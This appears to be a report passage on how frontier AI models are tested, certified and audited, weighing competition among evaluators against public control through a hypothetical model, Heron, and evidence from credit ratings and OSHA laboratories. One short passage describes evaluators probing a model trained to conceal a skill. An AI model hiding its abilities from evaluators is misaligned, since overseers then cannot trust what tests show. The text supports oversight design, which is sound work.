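# Competition and public control in the testing and certification of frontier AI

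## What has to be done to test and certify a frontier AI system?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built directly on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at performance no more than a year behind the state of the art. The companies that train these models, called developers, test them for dangerous abilities, and some also let outside bodies, called evaluators, do so. Several US laws and bills use the term "independent verification organization" for a private evaluator that a public authority has licensed or designated.

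Toys and electrical goods have undergone outside testing for decades. Specialists call this work conformity assessment, which means showing that a product meets specified requirements. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the usual parts: a standard, an examination, a decision on the evidence, a public statement, and some oversight of the examiners. Testing and certifying a frontier AI system involves these five jobs and three more, for a total of eight. Someone must make the political choice of how much danger is acceptable, someone must invent the tests, and someone must have the power to enforce the result.

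### One model, eight jobs

Suppose a company finishes training a model called Heron, and people want to know whether it would substantially help a novice make a biological weapon.

| Job | What it means for Heron | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what risk is acceptable | Choose how much added danger to bear in return for the model's uses | A legislature, or a regulator under a statute; by default, the developer |
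| Write the standard | Turn that choice into a requirement that someone can check | A standards body, a government institute, an industry association, the developer |
| Invent test methods | Find a safe stand-in for the dangerous task and a way to score it | Universities, evaluators, government institutes, developers |
| Run the tests | Put the model and the test subjects to work and record what happens | The developer's staff, a private evaluator, a government institute |
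| Judge the evidence | Decide whether the results meet the standard | The evaluator's reviewers, an expert panel, a regulator |
| Issue a certificate | Put a name to a public statement that Heron meets the standard | A private certifier or a public agency |
| Accredit the evaluators | Check that the testers and certifiers are competent and independent | A public agency, or a non-profit body with public recognition |
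| Enforce | Fine the developer, restrict Heron or take it out of use | A regulator or a court |

Test results don't determine how much risk is acceptable. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft bill that the developer Anthropic has suggested to Congress. The bill would have government act only on an imminent risk of an event that could kill 50 or more people or do $1 billion of damage. One could argue for a threshold of 5 deaths or 5,000, and biology would not settle the argument. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers, not evaluators, to make this choice.

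If the legislature settles on "no substantial help", a standards body must then turn that phrase into something testers can check. It might write that access to Heron must not raise novices' success at a harmless stand-in task by more than five percentage points over internet search alone. This is an outcome standard, which fixes the result and leaves the method open. Carnahan and Phelps contrast two kinds of standard for a water pipe. One sets the pressure the pipe must withstand, while the other requires copper of a given gauge, which prevents manufacturers from trying steel. They also warn that a standard for a coffee pot's cord does not establish that the pot is electrically safe if it ignores the heating element. Similarly, a standard for Heron's typed answers would not establish that Heron gives no substantial help if it ignored what Heron can do when connected to laboratory software.

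Testers can't let novices try to build a weapon, so they use substitutes such as an exam written by virologists or a supervised bench exercise with a harmless organism. The exam is cheap but may measure book knowledge and miss practical skill. An evaluator could administer it flawlessly and still learn little about the weapons risk, which is why Kalkar and colleagues separate competence in applying a method from evidence that the method supports the claim. They propose that separate validation institutions do the studies that supply this evidence.

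Designing a test and running it are separate jobs that different organisations can do. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 joint exercise by the international network of government AI safety institutes. Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing and analysis, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. The European Union's AI Office ran tests that others had designed. The study also covers twelve African evaluation projects. Across its cases, evaluators who controlled a test's design were at most partially independent when someone else controlled the computing power, data and model access.

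Of 100 novices working with Heron, 16 complete the stand-in task, compared with 10 of 100 who have only a search engine. The six-point gap is over the five-point limit. But its standard error is √(0.16 × 0.84/100 + 0.10 × 0.90/100), or about 4.7 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −3 to +15. The data are therefore consistent with anything from no help at all to three times the permitted help. Heron fails if the developer must prove that the help is below five points, but passes if a regulator must prove that it is above five. Narrowing the interval to three points either side would take about 960 people in each group.

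Whoever judges the evidence applies a rule about the burden of proof, and the people who ran the trial have no special standing to choose that rule. Kalkar and colleagues express this as the principle that evaluators' findings are "evidence, not verdicts". They would also let an evaluator report that the evidence is insufficient, so that a developer gains nothing by holding information back.

A certificate makes the judgement public and defines its scope, for instance a particular version of Heron, for particular uses, until a set date. The body that issued it can suspend or withdraw it, but Heron can keep running unless somebody with legal power orders it to stop or a law makes the certificate a condition of operating. US rules on children's products therefore combine outside testing with civil and criminal penalties, import checks and recalls.

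### What each word lets a reader conclude

An evaluation is a test, or a set of tests, of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or whether safeguards can stop it. The result shows how one version of the model, set up in one way, scored on one procedure. A laboratory can report that score without judging whether it is good enough.

An audit examines whether a developer's practices and claims meet a stated criterion. It can cover things that no test of Heron would reveal, such as whether the company really ran the tests it reported, or whether employees who found a problem had the power to delay the release. The less the auditor takes on trust, the more a reader can conclude from the audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies, while at the highest the auditor could rule out material deception.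 They judge the upper two levels not yet feasible. The criterion matters as much as the level of assurance. An auditor can hold a company to its own policy, to the law or to industry practice, and a company that claims only that "we thought about safety before deploying this system" can easily pass an audit against its own claim.

Certification is a formal statement, on which others may rely, that a system or a developer meets a stated standard. *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary published by ISO/IEC, reserves the word for statements by third parties, which are independent of the supplier and have no interest as users in what they certify. A statement issued by the supplier is called a declaration. A consultant who acts on the supplier's behalf and under its control still counts as the supplier, so hiring outsiders does not by itself produce a certificate. A certificate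 does not by itself provide a legal guarantee.

Accreditation is the approval of an evaluator, not a model, as competent and independent. When the law requires this approval, it is usually called licensing. Accreditation should also be narrow. Kalkar and colleagues would require an evaluator approved for classroom tutoring software to get a fresh approval before testing cyberattack capabilities. For Heron, a firm with an excellent record in hacking tests would still have to show that it can run a laboratory trial with novices.

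People tend to think "tested" and "certified" mean more than they do. Financial auditors call this the expectations gap. The public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors undertake to give only reasonable assurance.

### Why a certificate is an unusual thing to buy

A developer that buys a certificate wants other people to accept it. The hospital that installs Heron, the insurer that covers the hospital and the public all rely on the certificate, but none of them chose the certifier or negotiated its fee. This arrangement, in which the examined company chooses and pays its evaluator, is called developer-pays, or issuer-pays in finance. It allows evaluator shopping, in which a developer looks for the evaluator most likely to give a favourable result.

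Buyers would struggle to notice bad certification of frontier AI, whereas in most markets they eventually punish bad quality. A careful certifier might pass only models with a 0.1% yearly chance of contributing to a catastrophe, while a careless one passes models with a 1% chance. The chance of five years without a catastrophe would then be about 99.5% with the careful certifier and 95% with the careless one. An observer who saw five years without a catastrophe could infer almost nothing about which certifier had done the work, even though the risk differed tenfold.

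Handing the work to government does not eliminate the problem, because a government body can still be subject to regulatory capture, in which a body set up to oversee an industry comes to serve that industry's interests. Money, shared careers and a shared outlook can all cause it. Writers on AI also extend the term to private evaluators, with some reason. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified people that overlaps heavily with developers' own staff and contractors.

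### Kettles, drugs and models

Kettles go through the chain easily. UL, a private testing organization, has its mark on 22 billion products a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. In the European Union, a manufacturer can often test against common standards and declare conformity itself, while an accredited outside body assesses high-risk products. Carnahan and Phelps say that self-declaration generally suits cases where a failure would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with it. It suits Heron poorly, because a recall cannot take back advice that somebody has already used.

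The methods for testing frontier AI are also new. US drug regulators expect a company to show that its analytical procedures suit their purpose, and food safety is based on more than a century of science. According to Kalkar and colleagues, there are not yet criteria for certifying AI evaluators professionally, or institutions to grant the certification.

AI systems also change quickly after testing, whereas the tablet in the pharmacy contains the same compound as the tablet in the trial. Leading AI developers release a new model about every two months on average, and they adjust the software around it between releases. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A trial with nearly two thousand novices could easily outlast the version of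 Heron under test.

The most informative version of Heron to test is one without the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. If the public version declines every question about pathogens, testers learn how well the refusals work but little about what a person who got round them would obtain. A laboratory can buy a kettle to test, but the version of Heron without safeguards is not for sale, and only the developer can supply it. At present, developers also largely decide who tests, for how long, and what the public hears about the testing.

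The remaining difference is who gets hurt. A faulty kettle burns its owner, who can complain, sue or switch brands, and a patient accepts a drug's risks in the hope of benefiting from it. Most victims of a biological attack would have had no dealings with Heron's developer, so customers' caution would do little to protect them. The developer knows more about the risk than outsiders do and would bear only part of the harm, which is the classic reason to expect it to spend too little on prevention.

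### Three things called competition

Debates about testing AI often turn on whether competition is good for it, and the word covers three different rivalries.

Evaluators can compete for clients. If two accredited firms bid to test Heron, the developer can choose between them based on price, speed, expertise or, worse, leniency.

Test methods can compete too. One institute uses a virology exam and another uses a laboratory exercise, and researchers compare them to see which better predicts what novices can do. This competition doesn't require paying clients, since a government could fund it with grants or run several methods side by side in its own laboratory.

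States or countries compete when they adopt different rules and companies or other lawmakers respond to the difference. Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028, while California has created an official status for evaluators but does not require any developer to hire one. Lawmakers elsewhere can copy what works, and developers can favour the place with the least demanding rules if the law allows it.

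A testing and certification system can have one of these rivalries without the others, and it can allow competition in one job while forbidding it in another. In European product testing, private laboratories compete for manufacturers' business, but *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) requires each member state to appoint a single body to accredit them. These national bodies work on a not-for-profit basis and may not compete with one another, according to European Accreditation, their regional association. For frontier AI, the same choice is open for each of the eight jobs: which to leave to rival evaluators, which to bind with a common standard, and which to give to a public authority.

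## What can competition among evaluators achieve?

Supporters of competition hope it will produce better tests, more specialised evaluators, lower prices and shorter waits. They also expect several evaluators to catch dangers that a single evaluator would miss, and to be harder to capture. These benefits arise in different ways, and a system can have some without the others.

### Finding better tests

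The economist Friedrich Hayek's 1968 lecture *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (English translation, 2002) makes the classic argument for competition as a way to find facts that otherwise "would remain unknown or at least would not be used". If a government knew which test best predicted whether Heron would help a novice make a biological weapon, it could require that test. But nobody yet knows whether a virology exam, a bench exercise or something else does this best. The argument for letting evaluators try different methods is therefore strong for frontier AI but weak for coffee pot cords, because engineers settled how to test those long ago.

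In an ordinary market, buyers show which product is better by switching to it. Its maker then earns more, and competitors copy the product. Buyers of AI certificates mostly can't do this, because they can rarely tell a careful certifier from a careless one. Competing evaluators might therefore produce many different tests without anyone learning which ones to keep.

Sabel and Zeitlin (2011) describe an arrangement called experimentalism that could fill this gap. A central body, local units and outside stakeholders set provisional goals and ways to measure progress. The local units choose their own methods. In return, they report regularly on their performance and take part in a peer review that compares their results with those of units using other methods. The participants then revise the framework based on what they have learned. *Experimentalist governance*, a chapter on the same idea,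 cites food safety and air-traffic safety as working examples and presents the approach as suited to problems where nobody can fix precise goals and methods.

Peer review could push evaluators to improve their tests, as competition for sales pushes manufacturers to improve their products. Suppose three evaluators each devise a test for hidden abilities, and a government institute gives all three a version of Heron that it has trained to conceal a harmless skill. The evaluators report their findings, and any who exposed the skill explain their method to the others. After several rounds, the better methods should spread. Developers don't need to choose or pay the evaluators for this to work.

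Evaluators need to share their results, but commercial competition discourages this, because a firm that makes money from a better test has a reason to keep it secret. Publishing everything is also risky, because a developer could train its next model on the test questions. The most likely compromise is for evaluators to share methods with each other and with the public authority, but not with developers. Government would then have to pay for new methods or make this disclosure a condition of an evaluator's licence.

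Even when competition produces new methods, they may not serve the public. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) argues that innovation has inherently unpredictable consequences, so rapid discovery does not prove a benefit to the common good. An evaluator under competitive pressure might find a better way to detect danger, but it might also find a cheaper way to produce a report that looks thorough.

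### Can a stricter evaluator attract customers?

In at least one market, a new evaluator was stricter than the incumbent, though a newcomer can always try to win clients through leniency. For decades A.M. Best was almost the only agency that rated the financial strength of US insurers. Standard & Poor's (S&P), already well known for rating bonds, entered in the late 1980s. It issued full ratings on only 25 property-liability insurers in 1992 and on more than 250 by the end of the decade. *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market* (Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, 2012) uses this case to examine how a second agency gets business when nearly every potential client already has a rating.

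In their explanation, a single grade covers companies of differing quality. Suppose "excellent" covers insurers whose yearly chance of failure runs from 0.1% to 0.5%. Customers who see only the grade will treat an insurer at 0.1% as if it were average for that grade. That insurer would pay for a second rating that sets it apart, but the rating can do this only if it excludes weaker companies. The new agency therefore has a commercial reason to be stricter.

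To test this, Doherty and colleagues needed a measure of quality that didn't come from either agency. They used regulatory accounts to estimate each insurer's chance of failing within a year, drawing on 24,236 yearly records of solvent insurers and 217 of insurers that failed. From 1989 to 1998, the average insurer with an S&P rating had an estimated chance of failure 56% lower than the average insurer with an A.M. Best rating. Yet the two agencies' average grades were very similar. When both rated the same insurer in the same year, their grades matched 57.7% of the time, and S&P's was lower 38.3% of the time and higher 4.0% of the time.

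On average, S&P's grade was 0.35 of a step lower than A.M. Best's. This understates the difference in standards, because insurers that expected a good result from S&P were more likely to apply. After correcting for that, Doherty and colleagues put the difference at 0.43 of a step. A.M. Best may also have reacted to the competition. In 1992 it split its top grade, A+, into A++ and A+. Insurers graded A++ had an average estimated chance of failure of 0.18%, compared with 0.27% for those graded A+. Doherty and colleagues don't consider the split conclusive evidence of a reaction, but their theory predicts it.

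This result may only partly carry over to AI. No law required insurers to get a rating from S&P, so those that paid for one did so to persuade customers. Corporate customers cared about ratings, and brokers often would not recommend an insurer that A.M. Best rated below A-. Insurers that mainly sold home and car cover, where state funds protect policyholders, were less likely to want a second rating. The theory also assumes that an agency can observe a company's true quality, which AI evaluators often can't. The result does not hold for every kind of rating either. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, by Becker and Milbourn, found that bond ratings rose and predicted default less well as a third agency gained market share.

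A strict certifier of Heron would need customers who could tell its certificate from a lenient one and would pay more for a model that had it. A law that accepts a certificate from any licensed evaluator gives the developer little reason to seek a stricter one. Grades would help, since a plain pass doesn't distinguish a model that barely met the standard from one that met it easily. But customers will pay only for protection they value. A hospital might well pay extra for evidence that Heron gives sound medical advice, but it has much less reason to do so for evidence that Heron won't help a stranger make a weapon. Demand for strictness is therefore likely to be weakest for the dangers that matter most to the public.

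### Opening a closed market for testing

Safety testing of US workplace equipment shows how competition can improve price, speed and specialisation. In the early 1970s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, began to require that a "nationally recognized testing laboratory" approve certain equipment. It named two, Underwriters Laboratories (UL) and Factory Mutual, and gave others no workable way to qualify. MET, a small laboratory in Baltimore, applied in 1974. According to Compliance Engineering's *Lenny and Goliath* (1995), a trade-magazine history sympathetic to MET, two lawsuits followed, and a federal judge eventually ordered OSHA to finish a new rule within 120 days.

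OSHA published the rule in the Federal Register in April 1988. It removed the names of UL and Factory Mutual from 23 provisions and opened the work to any laboratory that met four requirements. The laboratory must have suitable staff and equipment, monitor products after approval (including by factory inspections where needed), be completely independent of manufacturers and employers, and have fair procedures for reports and complaints. A laboratory doesn't have to test every kind of product. OSHA mentioned that one could test only safety cans, which hold flammable liquids. OSHA still recognises each laboratory for a particular set of test standards, and each laboratory puts its own mark on the products it certifies.

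OSHA itself still decides which equipment needs approval and which laboratories may approve it, and it audits those laboratories afterwards. Outside organisations write most of the test standards, but OSHA defines what makes a standard acceptable and must approve any standard outside that definition before a laboratory uses it. OSHA also removes outdated standards. The trade publication Lab Manager describes how OSHA deleted several withdrawn standards from its programme and identified a UL standard as the replacement for one of them.

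The laboratories therefore compete on service while using largely the same standards. UL had developed most of the standards in use in 1988 through a national consensus process, and one prospective competitor told OSHA that it intended to use only UL's standards. The programme is therefore weak evidence on whether competition produces better tests.

There is somewhat more evidence on price and speed. By 1995 more than ten laboratories had recognition, and manufacturers could get quotes from several of them. Compliance Engineering reports that costs had fallen and lead times had improved dramatically, but gives no figures. UL still held at least 80% of the market for certifying electrical appliances and similar equipment. Before the market opened, OSHA predicted no loss of safety, partly because Factory Mutual and others had testified that many laboratories could do the work, but that prediction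 doesn't show what happened to accidents afterwards.

Long waits for a licence then became a problem. In *Product Safety Laboratories* (2012), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that OSHA had four staff members to review applications, audit about 120 sites around the world and answer other agencies' questions. The two new laboratories approved in the previous five years had waited 2.6 and 5 years. OSHA's target was 12 to 18 months, and its staff actively worked on a new application for only about two and a half months on average. Another 12 applications had been pending for at least five years, which is as long as an approval lasts. Almost all of those were renewals, and a laboratory that applied for renewal on time could keep working, but the delays hurt laboratories that wanted to expand, one of which lost the specialists it had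 hired for the new work.

If one new model appeared every two months, about 15 would appear in 2.6 years. A public authority that intends to license competing AI evaluators needs enough staff to do so quickly, or the existing evaluators will face little competition. GAO noted that some other agencies use outside accreditors for parts of the job but make the key decisions themselves.

Specialisation should also suit frontier AI, since biology trials and hacking tests need different people and equipment. But Heron's abilities can combine. A biology laboratory might clear Heron's advice on pathogens and a security firm might clear its hacking, while nobody checks whether Heron can operate laboratory software and carry out the advice itself. Somebody has to be responsible for the whole model. On a smaller scale, OSHA's rule makes a laboratory that subcontracts a test keep primary responsibility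 for meeting the requirements.

Whether competition lowers prices depends on how much work each competitor has to repeat. Several firms can bid to run an automated exam, and choosing the cheapest competent bid saves money. But if a precise novice trial of Heron needs about 1,900 participants and three evaluators each run their own, they will need about 5,700 in total. Running one trial and having several evaluators examine the data would be cheaper, although they would then all depend on the same trial.

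### Three evaluators and one dangerous model

A common argument for having several evaluators is that one may catch what another misses. Whether this works depends on how the system combines their verdicts.

Suppose three evaluators test Heron. Each passes a dangerous model 30% of the time and fails a safe one 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, meaning that one evaluator's mistake doesn't change the chance of another's. If Heron is dangerous, the chance that all three pass it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. The chance that all three fail it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%, so the chance that at least one passes it is 65.7%.

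| Rule for granting the certificate | Dangerous model certified | Safe model refused |
|---|---|---|
| A single evaluator must pass it | 30% | 10% |
| Any one of three must pass it | 65.7% | 0.1% |
| Two of three must pass it | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| All three must pass it | 2.7% | 27.1% |

If a developer needs only one certificate, it can go from one evaluator to another until one passes its model. This evaluator shopping makes having three evaluators much worse than having one, even if all three are honest. A law could prevent it by requiring the developer to register each evaluation before it starts and disclose every result.

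The two-of-three rule certifies fewer dangerous models and refuses fewer safe ones than a single evaluator does. The all-three rule stops far more dangerous models, but it refuses more than a quarter of the safe ones. If 10 out of every 100 models are dangerous, moving from two of three to all three would stop about 1.9 more dangerous models and refuse about 22 more safe ones. The change is worthwhile if certifying one dangerous model does more harm than refusing about 12 safe ones, which is another judgment about acceptable risk.

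A failed test could also lead to an investigation instead of a refusal. At least one evaluator would flag the dangerous model 97.3% of the time. A public authority could then investigate each disagreement, though it would also end up investigating 27.1% of safe models. That may be acceptable if an investigation takes two weeks, but much less so if it takes a year.

These figures depend heavily on the evaluators' misses being independent. If all three evaluators miss exactly the same dangerous models, the miss rate stays at 30% under every rule. Suppose instead that only half of each evaluator's misses come from a shared blind spot, so that all three overlook the same 15% of dangerous models, and that the rest are independent. The all-three rule would then certify a dangerous model about 15.5% of the time, nearly six times the rate when all misses are independent. Adding more evaluators with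 the same blind spot could never bring the rate below 15%.

Evaluators with separate owners can still make the same mistakes. Three firms that use the same virology exam will share its gaps, and three firms that receive the same incomplete version of Heron from its developer will share the gaps in that version. Common test standards make results easier to compare and help new laboratories enter the market, but they also carry this risk. To guard against blind spots, an authority should therefore ask at least one evaluator to use a different method, and preferably different data and staff as well.

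Insurance offers some evidence that a private evaluator using a different method can cover a weakness in public rules. Basten and Kartasheva (2025), in *Who monitors climate risk of financial institutions?*, compared how the private rating agency A.M. Best and US insurance regulators treat natural-catastrophe risk. They found that A.M. Best assessed insurers' exposure more adequately than the regulators' capital standards did, and that its monitoring gave insurers a lasting incentive to manage the risk better.

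Evaluators can disagree often because one applies a stricter standard, even if they catch the same problems. A.M. Best and S&P gave different grades in 42.3% of the cases where both rated an insurer, but S&P's grade was lower in nine out of ten of those cases. Much of the disagreement therefore came from S&P's stricter standard, which A.M. Best could have matched by raising its own. For Heron, the useful evidence would be lists of the faults each evaluator found, which would show how far their findings overlap.

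### Capturing several evaluators at once

The same arithmetic applies to capture. Suppose each of three evaluators has an independent 20% chance of coming to serve the developer's interests. The chance that all three are captured is only 0.8%, but the chance that at least one is captured is 48.8%. Having several evaluators therefore protects the public if all of them must approve Heron or if any of them can publish a warning, but it makes things worse if the developer needs approval from only one.

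The chances of each evaluator being captured are unlikely to be fully independent. A handful of developers would be the main clients of every evaluator, and developers and evaluators draw on the same small pool of experts. Capturing three evaluators is much harder if they have different sources of income, recruit from different places and answer to different overseers. A university laboratory with a public grant, a government institute and a commercial firm would meet these conditions better than three commercial firms.

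Having several evaluators can also make each one easier to discipline, because a regulator can suspend an evaluator only if another can do its work. OSHA faced this problem with UL. It gave UL temporary recognition for five years from June 1988, after which UL had to apply for renewal (Federal Register, 1995). According to Compliance Engineering, UL was meanwhile exempt from requirements that applied to its new competitors, and an OSHA auditor concluded that some of UL's programmes appeared to go beyond what OSHA's interpretation of the rules allowed. Some of these programmes let manufacturers do part of the testing themselves.

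OSHA could hardly shut UL down, because UL certified so much of the country's electrical equipment, and there was no proof that the programmes had endangered anyone. In March 1995 OSHA issued a new interpretation that accommodated much of what UL was already doing, and it formally recognised the company in June. OSHA had reason to act this way even without any bias towards UL. It had licensed more than ten laboratories by then, but UL still did most of the work, and the others could not have replaced it at short notice. A regulator of frontier AI would be in the same position if it licensed ten evaluators and developers took nearly all their business to one.

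## When does competition make certificates less reliable?

A regulator that depends on one dominant evaluator can hardly discipline it. Ten evaluators of equal size create a different problem, because each relies for business on the companies it is supposed to judge.

### How leniency wins business

Imagine two licensed evaluators, Alder and Birch, that each charge $2 million to certify a frontier model. Alder tests a model called Heron, finds the results doubtful and refuses the certificate, so the developer loses months of sales. The developer takes its next model to Birch. If it does the same with the eight models after that, Alder will have lost $18 million in fees, and other developers will hear what happened.

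Birch can keep this business without lying. Testing involves dozens of small choices, such as how many novices to recruit, how long to look for ways round the safeguards and how to score a half-right answer. Birch can settle each one slightly in the client's favour, and its staff may believe they are being reasonable.

If the certificate is wrong, most of the people harmed will have no connection to either company. Birch might eventually be penalized, but even a penalty that would destroy the firm does little to deter it if the penalty is unlikely enough. Suppose a wrongly certified model has a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe, investigators would trace the failure to the test half the time, and the penalty would cost Birch its entire value of $100 million. The expected penalty is 0.01 × 0.5 × $100 million, or $0.5 million, compared with $18 million in fees.

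Real penalties are often milder. The accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of just $745,000, according to Scholl's *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, an opinion article against leaving AI oversight to competing private verifiers. Clients did abandon Arthur Andersen after fraud came to light at the energy company Enron, whose accounts it had audited. But governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms, because so few would be left.

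People who want strict certificates could in principle pay for them. Investors used to pay for credit ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies switched to charging the companies they rated. Becker and Milbourn cite the economist Lawrence White's explanation that cheap photocopying, which spread at about the same time, let one subscriber pass the ratings on to everybody else. A public certificate for Heron has the same problem. The hospital and its insurer would both benefit from a stricter one, but each would prefer that the other pay for it.

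### Publishing the best of three honest results

Evaluator shopping misleads people even when every evaluator is honest, and it misleads them more when the tests are noisier. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) showed this with a model in which every rating agency gives an unbiased forecast, but the issuer can look for the forecast it likes best.

Suppose Heron's true safety score is 60 out of 100 and the pass mark is 70. Three evaluators measure the score honestly, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with an average of zero. The developer sees all three results and publishes only the highest. On average, the published result is above the true score by about 0.85 standard deviations of the evaluators' errors.

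| Standard deviation of each evaluator's errors | Average published score | Chance of passing with one evaluator | Chance of passing with the best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 61.7 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 5 points | 64.2 | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| 10 points | 68.5 | 15.9% | 40.4% |

Shopping among testers more than doubles Heron's chance of passing when tests are noisy, but barely changes it when they are precise. Skreta and Veldkamp use this effect to explain why the upward bias in credit ratings appeared so late. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, but in their account, issuers had little incentive to shop until assets became complex enough for honest agencies to disagree.

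Readers who knew that the developer had hired three evaluators could subtract 8.5 points from the published score in the last row. They can't make this correction without knowing how many evaluators the developer approached, and some will accept the published score even if they know.

Developers also gain less from shopping if the evaluators tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.75, the average published score in the last row would fall from 68.5 to about 64.2. Asking evaluators to use different methods guards against shared blind spots, but it also gives developers more varied results to choose from, unless they must disclose every result.

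### Why economists' models disagree

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) supports competition. Lizzeri found that in some markets a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether a product meets a minimal standard, and can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

In a simple example of how this could work, products are worth anything from $0 to $100, with every value equally likely, and only the seller knows a product's value. A certifier that can inspect products for free offers to certify any product worth more than $0, for a fee of $50. Buyers assume that uncertified products are worthless, so all sellers pay the fee. Because every seller has a certificate, buyers learn nothing from it and pay the average value of $50, all of which goes to the certifier. If the certifier revealed exact values instead, its best fee would be $25, only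 the better half of sellers would pay, and it would earn an average of $12.50 per seller.

Competition can end this arrangement, because the owners of the best products would rather go to a rival that reveals more. Lizzeri showed that competition can lead to full revelation. But the certifiers in his model commit to a rule about what they will reveal and keep to it, so the model leaves out the leniency that Birch might use to attract clients.

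*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models rating agencies without that commitment. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and an agency receives private evidence that is usually right. The agency proposes a rating to the issuer, which pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors understand these incentives, while others trust whatever rating they see. If an agency rates an investment as good against its own evidence and the investment defaults, investors ignore the agency from then on. The agency therefore inflates its ratings whenever the fee exceeds the future business it expects to lose by doing so.

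Even when agencies are honest, two can produce a worse result than one, because the issuer needs only one of them to make a mistake in its favour. When they disagree, the issuer publishes only the good rating. Sophisticated investors infer that the missing rating was bad, but trusting investors buy too much. The issuer may raise the price until only trusting investors buy. Bolton and colleagues conclude that one honest agency produces a larger total benefit than two.

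Bolton and colleagues' comparison doesn't always favour monopoly. Two honest agencies do better than one that inflates its ratings. If all agencies inflate, their number hardly matters, and the market would work better with no ratings at all. Monopoly's advantage also depends on having enough trusting investors, because issuers gain nothing by shopping for ratings if every investor sees through it. The paper also considers a rule that makes the issuer buy ratings from both agencies. Both would then rate honestly, and the outcome would be better than with two agencies and no rule. In this model the harm comes from the issuer's freedom to pick among results, and having two agencies is useful when the issuer can't do that.

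Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, asks when a certifier will stay honest for fear of losing its reputation. His model applies to the example with products worth $0 to $100 if one new seller arrives each year. An honest certifier that reveals exact values for a $25 fee earns $12.50 a year on average. A seller with a poor product would pay up to $75 for a false certificate of top quality. The bribe need not be cash. Strausz cites Andersen, which allegedly got other lucrative work from Enron.

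If the certifier values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, its future honest income is worth nine years' earnings, or $112.50, so it refuses the $75 bribe. If it shares the market equally with a rival, its future honest income is worth only $56.25, and it takes the bribe. In this example, no other fee would keep the two rivals honest. Strausz concludes that honest certification tends towards monopoly and needs high fees, sometimes higher than an ordinary monopolist would charge.

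Buyers in this model always discover the product's true quality after they use it, and they abandon the certifier after a single false certificate. Neither assumption is likely to hold for the risk that Heron helps someone make a biological weapon. If only one false certificate in ten were discovered, the monopolist would accept a $75 bribe, because its expected loss of future income would be only $11.25. Strausz's argument for a single certifier is therefore much weaker for rare catastrophes, since reputation would restrain neither one certifier nor several.

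How sellers use certificates also matters. *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets* presents a model in which a second certifier's entry disciplines the market when sellers go to one certifier, but may make reputation less effective when they hold several certificates.

### Bonds after the rise of Fitch

Corporate bond ratings offer a test of these theories, because Moody's and S&P dominated the market until a third agency, Fitch, grew. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied by industry, with its average share rising from 8% in 1995–2000 to 28% in 2001–2006 in construction, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water and truck transport. Becker and Milbourn used these differences to study how Moody's and S&P responded to competition from Fitch.

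Where Fitch's market share was low, companies that S&P graded as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it graded as safe enough for cautious investors. They were only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch's share was high. The estimate comes from one of several calculations, but it suggests that the grades had become much worse at separating risky companies from safe ones.

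Ratings shopping is an unlikely explanation, because Moody's and S&P rated nearly all publicly issued corporate bonds in the United States whether or not the issuer paid. A company could add a rating from Fitch but couldn't avoid the other two. Becker and Milbourn therefore favour an explanation close to Strausz's, in which competition reduced the future profits from a reputation for accuracy.

Becker and Milbourn tested whether Fitch had instead grown fastest in industries where companies were already becoming hard to rate. If it had, accounting figures should also have predicted default less well in those industries, but they didn't. Becker and Milbourn also repeated the analysis using only the growth predictable from Fitch's share in 1995. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for unobserved differences between industries and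 found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. The evidence that competition inflated bond ratings is therefore disputed.

Evidence from ratings of governments is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined ratings from 2000 to 2016 and found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after a fourth agency, DBRS, gained share. DBRS seems to have been fairly lenient, so the older agencies did not simply match its leniency.

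Competition seems to work better among the analysts who advise investors on shares, where research by Hong and Kacperczyk, cited by Becker and Milbourn, found positive effects. The institutional investors who use the analysts' advice pay for it indirectly, and short-term forecasts soon turn out right or wrong. Many corporate bonds, by contrast, get their first rating 10 or even 20 years before they fall due. Certification of Heron is more like bond rating, both in who pays and in how long it takes to learn whether the assessment was right.

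### Car inspectors and bank supervisors

In New York State, for example, private garages carry out the compulsory vehicle-emission tests. Drivers want to pass because failing means a repair bill, but the exhaust mostly affects other people.

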